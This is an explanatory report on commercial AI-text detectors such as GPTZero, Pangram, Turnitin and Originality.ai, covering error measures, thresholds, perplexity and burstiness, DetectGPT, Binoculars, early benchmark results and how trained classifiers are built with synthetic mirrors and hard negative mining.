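# Commercial AI-text detectors such as GPTZero: why their accuracy has been poor, and how far it has improved

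## What does an AI-text detector do, and what does "accuracy" mean?

An AI-text detector is software that estimates how likely it is that a language model wrote a passage. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words and can use them to generate text. The best-known product that runs on one is ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on November 30, 2022. The first commercial detector went on sale in the same month, and schools and publishers now use detectors to check essays and articles.

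Many of these products soon got a bad reputation because they accused human writers of using AI, missed AI text, and advertised accuracy figures that outside testers could not reproduce. Detectors have since improved enough that an accurate description of them from 2023 is largely wrong in 2026.

In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven widely used detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL, a test of English. On average the detectors flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-written. Schnell (2026) recounts the experiment in *Who Wrote This?* and warns that its result may not hold for current systems. When Epoch AI, a research group, tested detector versions from June 2026 on 495 passages by well-known human authors, GPTZero and Pangram flagged none and Originality.ai flagged 19. Established authors are probably an easier test than language learners, so the comparison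 may overstate how much the tools have improved. Originality.ai has since run its latest detector on the TOEFL essays, and the results in *Introducing Originality.ai 5.0 and 5.0 Max* work out to one essay wrongly flagged out of 91. But those essays have been public for three years, and any vendor could have trained on them.

### From passage to verdict

A detector has only the finished text to work from. It has no access to drafts or to the writer at work, and it cannot question the author, which is why Schnell treats detection as reasoning backward from the text to the process that produced it. GPTZero needs at least 250 characters, or roughly 50 words. Turnitin needs between 300 and 30,000 words of qualifying prose, according to UW-Superior's guide for teaching staff, *How to Use and Interpret Turnitin AI Writing Detection*.

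The detector gives the passage a numerical score. Some early tools based it on perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the words are according to a language model, while others use a neural network trained on labeled examples. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, write the score as *s*, between 0 and 1, with a higher score meaning the text is more likely to be AI-written. The detector then flags the passage if *s* ≥ *τ*, where *τ* is a threshold. Vendors choose their own thresholds, which their APIs (the interfaces through which other software submits texts) do not disclose.

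A detector usually shows the user a label with a percentage. GPTZero estimates a probability for each of three classes, "AI", "Mixed" and "Human", and shows the most likely one with a statement of confidence. According to GPTZero's current help page, "highly confident" corresponds to an error rate below 2%, "moderately confident" to about 10%, and "uncertain" to 14% or more. A more detailed scan also colors sentences yellow if they pushed the whole document's result toward AI and green if they pushed it toward human. Yellow does not mean GPTZero has found that AI wrote that particular sentence, and uncolored sentences can still affect the score.

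Six products come up repeatedly in the tests and disputes. GPTZero is a stand-alone detector that many teachers use on student work. Turnitin, whose plagiarism checker was already standard in schools and universities, added AI detection in April 2023. The company reported that the detector processed 38.5 million submissions in its first six weeks (THE Journal, *Turnitin AI Detector Analyzed 38M Submissions in its First 6 Weeks*, 2023). By July, its chief product officer said, almost 98% of the institutions using Turnitin had switched the feature on (Campus Technology, *Turnitin AI Detection Rates*, 2023).

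Originality.ai sells mainly to marketers, writers and web publishers, and says it launched three days before ChatGPT. Copyleaks is another plagiarism-checking company, with customers in education and business. Outsiders have less information about it. Adam and Cui report in *GPTZero AI Detection Benchmarking* that Copyleaks blocked their account, saying their evaluations broke its terms of service. ZeroGPT is a free website where anyone can paste in a text, and is unrelated to GPTZero despite the name. Pangram is popular among journalists, according to CJR's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026). The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake* reports that Pangram's monthly users rose from 2,700 in June 2025 to 120,000 a year later.

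### The error measures

A detector can wrongly flag a human text as AI (a false positive) or pass an AI text as human (a false negative). Adam and Cui illustrate the usual measures with an imaginary test in which a detector flags 5 of 1,000 human texts and misses 10 of 1,000 AI texts.

| Measure | What it is | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate (FPR) | Share of human texts that the detector flags | 5 / 1,000 | 0.5% |
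| False negative rate (FNR) | Share of AI texts that it misses | 10 / 1,000 | 1% |
| Recall | Share of AI texts that it flags (1 − FNR) | 990 / 1,000 | 99% |
| Precision | Share of flagged texts that really are AI | 990 / 995 | 99.5% |
| Accuracy | Share of all texts that it labels correctly | 1,985 / 2,000 | 99.25% |

The FPR is calculated only from human texts and the FNR only from AI texts, so adding more texts of the same sort doesn't change either rate. Precision and accuracy do change with the proportion of AI texts. The 99.5% precision here depends on half the texts being AI-written. When AI texts are rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of the flagged texts.

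One more measure leaves the threshold out altogether. AUROC is the probability that a random AI text gets a higher score than a random human text:

AUROC = Pr[*s*ᵢ > *s*ⱼ | text *i* is AI, text *j* is human]

A value of 1 means that every AI text outranks every human one, and 0.5 is what coin-tossing would achieve.

### Moving the threshold

Raising the threshold makes a detector flag fewer human texts but miss at least as many AI ones. Jabarian and Imas measured this on 1,992 human passages from novels, news, blogs, résumés and reviews, with matching AI passages from each of four language models. When they raised Pangram's threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, its FPR fell from 0.1% to zero, while its miss rate on text by Claude Opus 4 rose from 1.2% to 2.9%. For Originality.ai, the same change cut the FPR from 0.27% to 0.11% and raised the miss rate from 30% to 42%.

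GPTZero's FPR stayed at 0.71% at every threshold tested, and its miss rate on Claude Opus 4 text stayed at about 3%. (GPTZero objects that the researchers read the wrong field of its API, so the product's own error rates may be slightly different.) We would expect such stable rates if most scores are close to 0 or 1, because moving a threshold in the middle would then reclassify almost no texts. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) reports this pattern for Pangram, which scored human text 0 and AI text 1 with few exceptions.

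The threshold also explains how a detector can have a very high AUROC and still perform badly. On novel excerpts by Claude Opus 4, Originality.ai's AUROC was 0.9999, so its ranking was almost perfect. But many of the AI excerpts scored low, and ranked above the human ones only because those scored even lower. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector missed 37% of Claude Opus 4's passages across all genres. Jabarian and Imas found that the best threshold for novels was 0.0032, at which Originality.ai missed only 0.2% of that model's excerpts, with an FPR of 0.25%. They could find this threshold because they knew which excerpts were AI-written, but customers don't know that about the text they check, which is a reason to prefer error rates at a fixed threshold when judging a product as people use it. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) also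 uses error rates at a fixed threshold, because AUROC captures only relative ranking.

Jabarian and Imas propose that an institution start from the harm it most wants to avoid by setting the highest FPR it can tolerate, say 0.5%. It then adjusts each detector's threshold to stay under that cap and compares how much AI text each one misses.

Users can change how many texts a detector flags without setting a numerical threshold, by deciding which of its labels count as a flag. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran GPTZero on the essays in 7,462 applications to an American master's program. Essays from 2020 predate ChatGPT, so the researchers could treat every flag from that year as a false positive.

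| Rule for counting an essay as AI (GPTZero) | Essays flagged, 2020 | Essays flagged, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| "AI" label, high confidence | 0.1% | 29.4% |
| "AI" label, any confidence | 0.3% | 32.6% |
| "AI" or "Mixed" label, high confidence | 0.8% | 44.9% |
| "AI" or "Mixed" label, any confidence | 1.4% | 53.7% |

The loosest rule flags 24 percentage points more of the 2025 essays than the strictest, and its false positive rate is 1.3 points higher. If human essays in 2025 were much like those of 2020, false positives can explain only a small part of the 24-point difference. However, the looser rules measure something different, because they also count "Mixed" essays, in which AI wrote only a part.

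The error rate also depends on whether one counts essays or applicants. Each applicant submitted five essays, and a single flag was enough to count the applicant as an AI user. In 2020, this happened to 0.7% of applicants under the strictest rule and 6.4% under the loosest. An error rate that looks negligible per essay can seem larger to an admissions office, which makes decisions about applicants.

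### Why "99% accurate" says little

An accuracy figure combines two kinds of error, flagging human text as AI-written and missing AI text, but only the first can lead to a false accusation. In Adam and Cui's benchmark of academic peer reviews, Originality.ai scored 96.5% and Grammarly's detector 97.6%. Originality.ai wrongly flagged 53 of the 1,000 human texts, while Grammarly flagged 2. Grammarly missed 46 of the 1,000 AI texts, while Originality.ai missed 17. A university that wants to avoid false accusations should strongly prefer Grammarly's detector, even though the two accuracy figures are close. (GPTZero competes with both companies, but the arithmetic holds whoever ran the test.) *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) reports a starker case, in which ZeroGPT reached 80% accuracy on Arabic articles but wrongly flagged 38% of the human-written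 ones.

A detector's measured accuracy also depends on the texts used to test it. Epoch AI had three language models write 297 passages from a basic prompt of a few words, and another 297 after reading five passages by a particular author and being told to imitate the style. Pangram missed none of the basic passages and 30 of the imitations, GPTZero missed 2 and 32, and Originality.ai missed 1 and 53. On imitations of scientific writing, each detector missed roughly a quarter or more. A vendor that tested only text from basic prompts could truthfully advertise a detection rate close to 100%, while a teacher whose students have learned to supply writing samples would see many more misses. The result also depends on how "Mixed" verdicts are counted. Epoch AI counted them as misses, and counting them as catches would have cut Pangram's miss rate on imitations from 10.1% to 6.1%.

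Accuracy also depends on the mix of human and AI writing being tested. If one essay in a hundred is AI-written, a program that never flags anything is 99% accurate.

Accuracy figures also go out of date. GPTZero released 15 versions of its model in 2025, and Adam and Cui complain that academic papers often treat detectors as if they never changed. Their complaint is fair, though it also serves a vendor's interests. A result without a version or date could describe a model that has since been replaced, which accounts for some of the disagreement between published benchmarks.

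### What "50% AI" means

Turnitin's *AI writing detection in the classic report view* defines its AI score as the share of qualifying text that the model attributes to AI, excluding anything that is not long-form prose. A score of 50% therefore means that the model attributes half of the qualifying text to AI. Pangram's score is similar. According to its *What does your AI detection score mean?* (2026), a score of 30% on a ten-page paper means that about three pages have patterns typical of a language model.

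GPTZero's percentage is the model's confidence in its verdict on the entire document. A score of "100% AI" indicates certainty that AI wrote the whole text, and a score near 50% indicates doubt. GPTZero advises users to treat an uncertain result as "no clear signal either way". On another detector, 50% can mean that AI wrote half the essay.

Originality.ai has changed what its score means. In July 2026 its help page *Human-Written Content Flagged as AI* still described the score as a confidence signal, and warned that a score of 90% AI did not mean that AI had written 90% of the document. With version 5.0, in October 2026, the score became the percentage of AI in the text. A score under 10% now counts as "Likely Original", 10% to 80% as "Mixed Writing", and anything higher as "Likely AI". A client who compares an old report with a new one could easily mistake the new scale for a change in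 how much the writer uses AI.

A score can also measure how heavily AI has edited a text. Pangram has published a model, EditLens, that scores text from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI-generated). A middle score may describe a human draft that a language model has reworked throughout, rather than a text with separate human and AI halves.

After the first weeks of use, Turnitin found that false positives were more common when its detector attributed less than 20% of a submission to AI, and it put an asterisk next to those scores. It now shows neither the number nor the highlights for scores between 1% and 19%, according to Turnitin's *Why is the AI Writing Detection report score showing as *%?*. Pangram tells customers that there is no universal cutoff and that a school which bans all AI use might investigate a score of 15%.

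Even a score that is a confidence level needs careful interpretation. GPTZero's *How do I turn the probabilities from your API into outcomes?* explains a 90% score as being right 90% of the time "on similar documents", so the figure may not hold for other kinds of documents. Schnell points out that a detector calibrated on equal numbers of human and AI texts may not give correct probabilities in a classroom where AI essays are much rarer or much more common.

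## Why were the first commercial detectors so unreliable?

Edward Tian, a 22-year-old Princeton student, wrote GPTZero over his winter break and released it on January 2, 2023, about five weeks after ChatGPT came out. Smithsonian Magazine reported more than 30,000 users in the first week. Tian later put the number at half a million in *Perplexity, burstiness, and statistical AI detection*. On January 15, Tian and a few recent graduates released a second version that highlighted the sentences AI might have written, according to The Daily Princetonian.

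Other companies launched detectors soon afterwards. *Detecting LLM-Generated Text in Computing Education* (2023) surveyed the tools available that January and February, and excluded some as likely copies of a free detector that OpenAI had built for GPT-2, its 2019 language model. GPTZero relied on perplexity, and Tian wrote that dozens of other detectors, including ZeroGPT, Copyleaks and Originality.ai, mainly used the same kind of statistics. However, he was describing competitors and presumably had to infer their methods.

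### Perplexity

To score a finished text, a detector runs a language model over it from left to right and looks up the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next. Perplexity turns those probabilities into one number:

PPL = exp( −(1/*N*) · Σ ln *p*(*w*ᵢ | *w*₁, …, *w*ᵢ₋₁) )

Here *N* is the number of words, and *p*(*w*ᵢ | *w*₁, …, *w*ᵢ₋₁) is the probability of word *i* given the words before it. The detector takes the logarithm of each probability, averages the logarithms, reverses the sign, and undoes the logarithm with the exponential function. (Real models use tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but the arithmetic is the same.) Here are two invented four-word texts:

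| Text | Probabilities of the four words | Average logarithm | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 0.5, 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | −1.04 | about 2.8 |
| Surprising | 0.1, 0.02, 0.2, 0.05 | −2.70 | about 15 |

A perplexity of 2.8 means that the model's prediction of each word was, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 2.8 equally likely words.

A language model generates text mostly from words it rates as likely, so low perplexity seems to point to a machine. Tian's example is the sentence "Hi there, I am an AI", which a model would probably continue with "assistant". If the next word is "potato", the perplexity is much higher and a human author is more likely. His rule of thumb was that a text with a perplexity above 85 was more likely to have come from a person than a machine.

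That rule cannot carry over from one scoring model to another, because a better model gives almost any text a lower perplexity. In *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) scored famous texts with Falcon, an open language model. Their figure for the first chapter of *A Tale of Two Cities* converts to a perplexity of about 15, so a cutoff of 85 would label the chapter machine-written if Falcon did the scoring.

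### Burstiness and the first GPTZero

GPTZero's second measure, burstiness, is how much perplexity varies over a document. *On the Generalization of Training-based ChatGPT Detection Methods* (2023) describes it as the standard deviation of the sentences' perplexities. Four sentences with perplexities of 20, 22, 21 and 21 have a burstiness of about 0.7, while four with perplexities of 12, 60, 25 and 95 have a burstiness of about 32. Tian reasoned that a person might write one machine-like sentence by accident but would vary the wording over a whole document, whereas a model picks every word by the same rule.

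GPTZero counted low perplexity combined with low burstiness as evidence that a text was AI-written. According to its page *How do I interpret burstiness or perplexity?*, the company set no fixed threshold for burstiness and considered both measures along with several other features of the document. At one stage the two measures made up one of seven "indicators", which also included a text search and a neural network, so we can't attribute every early GPTZero error to them. GPTZero dropped both measures in autumn 2023, when it moved to a neural network, but Epoch AI's 2026 test still described it as using them.

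### Where the signal breaks down

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is, which is only loosely related to who wrote it, and detectors misclassified even famous documents. In July 2023, Ars Technica's *Why AI detectors think the US Constitution was written by AI* reported that GPTZero had labelled part of the Constitution "likely to be written entirely by AI". ZeroGPT gave a similar result, and passages from the Bible were also flagged. According to Tian, the Constitution is flagged because it appears many times in the models' training data, so they learn to produce text like it.

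Hans and colleagues' measurements support him. Their figure for the Constitution converts to a perplexity of just under 2, which means that Falcon's predictions were about as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely words at each step. Bob Dylan's "Blowin' in the Wind" scores about 3, while an unreleased song of his scores about 27. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, name the Declaration of Independence as another text on which perplexity methods fail. These errors did little direct harm because students rarely submit such texts as homework, but the same weakness matters when ordinary writing is predictable.

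Ars Technica gives the example of "I'd like a cup of coffee", which has low perplexity whoever writes it, unlike "I'd like a cup of spiders". People who write in a formal legal or academic style use many stock phrases, as do people with a small vocabulary, such as the language learners in Liang and colleagues' experiment.

Detectors can also make the opposite error, mistaking AI text for human writing, when the text answers an odd request. Hans and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The answer is unsurprising given the request, but the detector doesn't have the request, so "capybara" and "astrophysics" seem an unlikely pair. Falcon gave the text a perplexity of about 9, well above the average for both human and AI texts in their data, so a detector based on perplexity alone would classify it as human. The version of GPTZero available at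 the time put the chance of AI authorship at 49.71%, close to even odds.

Vendors also had to calculate perplexity with a different model from the one they were trying to detect. Mitchell, Lee and colleagues noted in *DetectGPT* (2023) that most commercial language models then returned probabilities for a text, but ChatGPT did not. The first GPTZero used a version of GPT-2 instead, so it measured how predictable ChatGPT's writing was to a much weaker model. Emi and Spero, who founded the rival company Pangram, suspected that this was why GPTZero did best on text from open models in their 2024 benchmark and failed on text from GPT-4. Their explanation is doubtful, since GPTZero says it stopped using perplexity in autumn 2023.

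Perplexity would have been an unreliable signal even if detectors had scored each text with the model that wrote it. Mitchell and colleagues did this using average log-probability, which ranks texts exactly as perplexity does. On news articles, the AUROC was 0.86 for GPT-2 and 0.77 for the much larger GPT-NeoX. On Wikipedia-style paragraphs, it fell from 0.91 to 0.71. It held up well only on short stories, at 0.97 and 0.93. So the signal was already weakening as models grew, even when the source model was known.

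Little of it remains in recent tests. *DetectZoo* (2026) reports a mean AUROC of 0.48 on news and 0.61 on Wikipedia-style text from six models. On the short passages in *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026), a threshold that flagged 5% of human texts caught 4.75% of AI texts on average, about the same as flagging passages at random.

However, Hans and colleagues got far better results from plain perplexity. With Falcon as the scorer, it reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 on news, stories and student essays written by ChatGPT. At a threshold that flagged 0.01% of human texts, it still caught 65% to 86% of the AI ones. Tian's idea was therefore reasonable for the ChatGPT of early 2023, when people used simple prompts and the human texts for comparison were of the same kind. But a commercial product has to handle whatever customers paste into it, and no single perplexity cutoff works for sonnets,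 lab reports and contracts alike.

### DetectGPT and Binoculars

Researchers tried to make the signal more reliable by comparing each text with its own baseline, so that an unusual subject or style would affect the result less.

DetectGPT, which Mitchell and colleagues at Stanford published in January 2023, compares a passage with slightly reworded copies of itself. A second model blanks out about 15% of the words, two at a time, and fills the gaps, and DetectGPT repeats this to make up to 100 copies. It then calculates

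*d*(*x*) = log *p*(*x*) − average of log *p*(*x̃*)

where *x* is the passage and *x̃* stands for the reworded copies. If a language model wrote the passage, it has already chosen wording that it rates highly, so most changes make the text less probable and *d* is clearly positive. Changes to a human passage can push the probability either way, and *d* stays closer to zero. An odd topic makes the original and the copies improbable alike, and largely cancels out.

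DetectGPT raised the AUROC for detecting news articles written by GPT-NeoX from 0.81, the best earlier result of its kind, to 0.95. In that test, GPT-NeoX itself scored the text. The results got worse when Mitchell and colleagues used a different model for scoring, which was the only option for text from ChatGPT. Making and scoring the altered copies of a passage also takes much more computing power than scoring the passage once. Emi and Spero later ran DetectGPT with a small substitute model, and it did so much worse than commercial detectors that they left it out of most of their comparison.

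Binoculars, Hans and colleagues' method, needs no copies and no access to the model that wrote the text. It uses two similar models, both versions of Falcon, and divides one measure of surprise by another:

*B* = log PPL / log X-PPL

The numerator is the logarithm of ordinary perplexity. X-PPL, or cross-perplexity, measures how surprising one model's predictions for the next word are to the other model, at each point in the text. It estimates how surprising machine writing on the same subject would be. Human writing tends to be more surprising than that, so a low ratio suggests AI. The capybara paragraph scored 0.73, well under the cutoff of 0.901, and Binoculars correctly labeled it as AI.

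Binoculars caught more than 90% of ChatGPT's texts at a false positive rate of 0.01%, without being trained on examples of AI writing. But it still had trouble with memorized texts, flagging three of 11 famous ones, including the Constitution and Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech. It caught almost 90% of the answers by the newer GPT-4 in an existing collection, but when Hans and colleagues generated new ones in March 2024, it missed 75 of 129. It missed only 4 of 129 by Google's Gemini. Those models have since been replaced, and the result mostly shows how quickly a good benchmark score could become outdated.

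### Fourteen detectors in the spring of 2023

What teachers could actually use in those months was the subject of the best-known early test. Weber-Wulff, Anohina-Naumeca and colleagues (2023), in *Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text*, ran 54 documents through 14 detectors between March and May 2023, which made 756 tests. Twelve of the detectors were free to use, and Turnitin and PlagiarismCheck gave the researchers access to their paid systems. There were nine documents of each of six kinds:

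- texts that the researchers and a colleague had written in English and never put online
- texts that they had written in other languages and translated with DeepL or Google Translate
- two sets of unaltered ChatGPT texts
- ChatGPT texts in which a person had swapped some words and reordered parts of sentences
- ChatGPT texts that the paraphrasing tool Quillbot had rewritten

The table gives the results for eight of the tools. Only confident right answers count as "correct". Verdicts that a text was partly or probably AI-written count as flags, and "unclear" verdicts count as misses.

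| Detector | Correct (of 54) | Human texts flagged (of 18) | AI texts missed (of 36) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turnitin | 41 (76%) | 0 | 10 |
| Compilatio | 40 (74%) | 0 | 11 |
| GPT-2 Output Detector | 39 (72%) | 2 | 12 |
| ZeroGPT | 32 (59%) | 0 | 13 |
| GPTZero | 29 (54%) | 9 | 3 |
| OpenAI's classifier | 29 (54%) | 0 | 16 |
| DetectGPT (public demo) | 25 (46%) | 0 | 13 |
| Content at Scale | 18 (33%) | 0 | 36 |

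No detector reached 80% accuracy. Content at Scale labeled every document as human-written, which gave it an accuracy of 33%. OpenAI's free GPT-2 detector ranked third, although OpenAI had trained it on text from a model several generations older than ChatGPT.

Most of the errors here were misses, although the early detectors are notorious for false accusations. Eight of the 14 tools flagged no human text. On average, all 14 missed about 20% of the unaltered ChatGPT texts, 52% of the hand-edited ones and 71% of the paraphrased ones.

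GPTZero was the exception, with the fewest misses and by far the most false flags. It made 9 of the study's 17 false flags, including all 3 on texts written in English. Weber-Wulff and colleagues concluded that it was unsuitable for academic use. The points they awarded imply that all nine flags were only GPTZero's middle verdict, that the text "may include parts written by AI". Six were on translated texts, whose English wording did come from a machine. But GPTZero still flagged three of the nine texts that people had written in English, a terrible rate for a tool that teachers were using on their students.

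With nine documents of each kind, a single document changes a rate by 11 percentage points, so small differences between tools mean little. The companies behind Turnitin and PlagiarismCheck also knew their tools were being tested. Some tools were inconsistent. Check for AI rated one document low risk, then rated it high risk five days later.

*On the Detectability of ChatGPT Content* (2023) found the opposite fault in GPTZero, which correctly identified 98.1% of human-written academic abstracts but only 24.3% of those by ChatGPT. Its detection rate fell from 42.5% to 8.1% as ChatGPT was given more material to work from. ZeroGPT, which advertised 98% accuracy, also labeled much of the AI text as human. The two studies used different kinds of text and probably different versions of GPTZero, and this one recorded only whether a text was judged human or AI, with no middle verdict. The makers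 have since replaced the products tested in both studies, so neither study shows how GPTZero or Turnitin performs now.

### OpenAI's own classifier

OpenAI had advantages that no start-up could match, since it had built ChatGPT and had enormous amounts of text. It also used a different method for the detector it released on January 31, 2023. It further trained a language model on pairs of human and AI texts about the same topic, with the AI texts coming from many models, including other companies'. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) reports that, on a "challenge set" of English texts, the detector labeled 26% of the AI texts "likely AI-written" and wrongly gave 9% of the human texts the same label.

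At those rates, the classifier misses three-quarters of AI texts, and if half the texts it checks are AI-written, about one in four of its flags is wrong. OpenAI had presumably picked difficult texts for its challenge set, and the classifier flagged none of the 18 human-written documents that Weber-Wulff and colleagues tested. But they found it less accurate than OpenAI's old GPT-2 detector, which it was meant to improve on. One likely reason is that OpenAI had set the threshold high to protect human writers, so many AI texts came back as "unclear" or "unlikely".

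OpenAI called its classifier "very unreliable" on texts under 1,000 characters, recommended it only for English, and told users not to base decisions mainly on it. It withdrew the classifier on July 20, 2023, because of its "low rate of accuracy". OpenAI later told teachers, in advice quoted in Schneier on Security's *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2023), that a detector it trained had labeled Shakespeare and the Declaration of Independence as AI-generated. It added that students with a formulaic or concise style might be at particular risk of such errors. This trained model thus made the kinds of errors one would expect from a detector based on perplexity.

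Trained detectors also depended heavily on the examples they were trained on. Mitchell and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-2 detectors, which had been trained on millions of samples, were about as good as DetectGPT on English news, but were much worse on medical writing and failed completely on German. OpenAI warned that its new classifier could also be extremely confident in a wrong answer when a text was very unlike its training data. The classifier came out only two months after ChatGPT, and people were already using ChatGPT for kinds of writing that no one had yet collected examples of.

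## How do trained classifiers work, and is GPTZero one of them?

Today's best detectors, including GPTZero, are trained classifiers, as was the detector OpenAI withdrew. A trained classifier is a neural network that learns from labeled examples, so its makers don't have to choose in advance a single property to measure, such as predictability. These detectors range from useless to very accurate, and much of the difference comes from the examples used to train them.

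### From text to score

A trained detector often starts out as an ordinary language model. In *DAMAGE*, Masrour, Emi and Spero (2025) describe a version of Pangram that they built on Mistral NeMo, an open model with about 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training normally adjusts). A language model converts the text so far into a long list of numbers, which it uses to predict the next token. Masrour and colleagues replaced the prediction step with one that weights these numbers and adds them up to produce a score for human or AI. They trained only this new step and some small add-on layers, leaving the original parameters unchanged.

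A perplexity detector uses only the probability of each word, but a trained classifier can use anything in the model's internal representation of the passage that helps tell human and AI text apart, which may include word choice, sentence structure or tone. The drawback is that nobody can say exactly which features the classifier relies on.

During training, the network scores a labeled text and then adjusts itself to reduce a penalty called the cross-entropy loss:

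loss = −ln *p*(correct label)

If the network gives a human essay a 99% chance of being human, the loss is 0.01 and training barely adjusts the network. At 10%, the loss is 2.3 and the adjustment is much larger. The network therefore learns mostly from examples it gets wrong, and Pangram's method depends on supplying enough of them.

### Human texts and their synthetic mirrors

Emi and Spero published the method in 2024. They began with about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier, because newer collections could contain AI text mislabeled as human. More than half the documents were reviews, and a quarter were books. Only 23,000, less than 0.1%, were student writing, although checking student work is one of the main uses of detectors.

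They also needed AI texts to compare with the human ones. Asking a language model for many texts on any subject would be simplest, but the two groups would then differ in ways unrelated to who wrote them. Suppose the human texts are mostly short restaurant reviews and the AI texts are mostly 500-word essays about technology. A classifier could separate them almost perfectly by length or subject. It would score very well on more texts from the same two sources, but it would flag a student's own 500-word essay about technology as AI-written.

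Emi and Spero's solution was the synthetic mirror, an AI text that matches a particular human text in topic and length. If the original is an 80-word, two-star review of a business called Corner Café, their template produces this prompt:

> Write a 2 star review for Corner Café. Make the review around 80 words long.

For an essay, they first ask a model to suggest a title for the human version, then ask for an essay of about the same length with that title. Some prompts also include the opening sentences of the original. This pushes the model toward the human author's style, so the two essays are harder to tell apart and the classifier can learn more from them.

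Models often begin a mirror with a phrase such as "Sure, here is an essay", and a classifier could learn to look for that phrase and little else. To reduce this risk, Emi and Spero tell the model to leave out titles, word counts and comments, and they filter out the most obvious giveaways that remain.

Mirrors can't remove the difference in date, since the human texts are all from 2021 or earlier and the AI texts are mostly newer. If people's writing changes, perhaps because they read so much AI text, the human examples will become less representative. Pangram says its old data works well for now, but that the company will have to adjust as language changes.

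### Hard negative mining

Matched pairs and a large training set were not enough to make a classifier reliable. Emi and Spero trained classifiers on larger and larger random samples, but performance leveled off at around 40,000 examples per type of writing, or about 400,000 in total. Even with a million examples, accuracy never rose above 98%. Pangram now says that 98% is easy to reach and "egregiously bad" for a detector, because it means one wrong verdict in every 50 documents.

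Emi and Spero's explanation is that most texts are too easy. After a little training, the network labels them correctly with near certainty, so their loss is close to zero and the network learns almost nothing from them. Emi and Spero's first classifier wrongly flagged 1.81% of human reviews, so a random batch of 10,000 more would contain only about 180 that it got wrong. *Pangram at GenAI Detection Task 3* (Emi, Spero and Masrour, 2025) describes this as a general problem with neural detectors, which tend to stop learning too early.

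Hard negative mining is a way to find those 180 reviews and others like them. A "negative" is a human text, and a "hard" one is a text that the classifier gets wrong. The technique comes from computer vision, where most of an image is background that a program can easily recognize. Pangram's version is a loop:

1. Train a classifier on about 360,000 texts, consisting of human originals and their mirrors.
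2. Run it on the large pool of human documents. Since a person wrote every document in the pool, every flag is a false positive.
3. Take up to 10,000 false positives from each type of writing, and generate a synthetic mirror for each one.
4. Add the false positives and their mirrors to the training set, and retrain the classifier.
5. Repeat until the new classifier is no better than the previous one.

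Adding the new mirrors to the training set matters as much as adding the human texts the classifier got wrong. With only the human texts, the classifier might learn that every stiff product review is human and start missing the AI ones. A mirror gives it an AI review of the same product, so it has to find a subtler difference. Mining also saves money, because generating mirrors for all 28 million documents would have been far too expensive.

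Emi and Spero kept about four million human documents out of the mining and used them to measure the false positive rate:

| Type of writing | Human documents available | FPR before mining | FPR after mining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 15,000,000 | 1.81% | 0.02% |
| Books | 7,000,000 | 0.85% | 0.01% |
| Scientific papers | 3,000,000 | 1.54% | 0.04% |
| Wikipedia | 1,000,000 | 5.34% | 0.05% |
| Questions and answers | 1,000,000 | 2.52% | 0.009% |
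| News | 500,000 | 0.55% | 0.001% |
| Creative writing | 300,000 | 1.51% | 0.02% |
| Learners of English | 165,000 | 1.44% | 0.01% |
| Student writing (not mined) | 23,000 | 0.75% | 0.04% |
| Email (not in training) | 16,000 | 6.60% | 0.00% |
| **Average, each type counting equally** | | **2.29%** | **0.02%** |

The average fell about a hundredfold. A bigger training set probably doesn't explain this, since adding random texts had stopped helping long before. Flagging fewer texts overall would also reduce false positives, and Emi and Spero don't give miss rates before and after mining. But at a false positive rate of 1%, the finished classifier caught more than 97% of the texts from each of the eight models in their benchmark, so it wasn't simply labeling everything human.

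The table has other weaknesses. Most of the held-out documents come from the same collections as the training texts, so the low rates apply to familiar kinds of writing. Email should be the exception, because Emi and Spero left it out of training, but they report two different results for it. The table shows no false positives after mining, while the text gives a rate of 0.8% on emails from the energy company Enron. The text also says that results on student writing did not change, although the table shows the false positive rate falling from 0.75% to 0.04%. Even if the test had included all 23,000 student texts, 0.04% would be only nine of them. The evidence that mining works is strong for reviews and books but much weaker for student essays.

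### What GPTZero trains

In *GPTZero*, Adam, Cui and colleagues (2026) describe a deep neural network that also learns from labeled human and AI texts. They chose this approach because trained networks do better than perplexity-style methods on the kinds of text they were trained on. GPTZero's training database contains about 28.5 million documents, close to the size of Pangram's 2024 pool, but GPTZero's total includes AI texts. More than half the documents are news articles, and fewer than 1% are essays.

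Besides choosing between Human, AI and Mixed, the network divides the AI class into three subclasses:

- **Pure AI:** a language model wrote the text.
- **Polished:** a person wrote the text and a language model edited it.
- **AI Paraphrased:** a language model wrote the text and AI then reworded it.

If the network has low confidence in the subclass, GPTZero uses the main class instead. This scheme classifies a human draft polished by a language model as AI, which many writers would dispute. To collect examples of polished text, Adam and colleagues have a language model improve a human document and measure how much the wording changes. They discard results that are nearly identical to the original or so different that a model could have written them without seeing it.

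GPTZero trains the network to judge the whole document and its individual sentences at the same time, by adding two losses together:

*L* = *L*_d + *α* · *L*_s

*L*_d is the loss for the document's class, *L*_s is the loss for labeling each sentence as human or AI, and *α* sets how much the sentences count. Take an invented document with two human sentences followed by two AI sentences, so that the correct class is Mixed. If the network gives Mixed a probability of 0.7, the document loss is −ln 0.7, or 0.36. Suppose that it rates the chance of AI authorship at 0.1 and 0.2 for the human sentences, and at 0.9 and 0.6 for the AI ones. The average sentence loss is then 0.24. With *α* at 0.5, the total loss is 0.36 + 0.5 × 0.24, or 0.48. (GPTZero does not publish the real value of *α*.)

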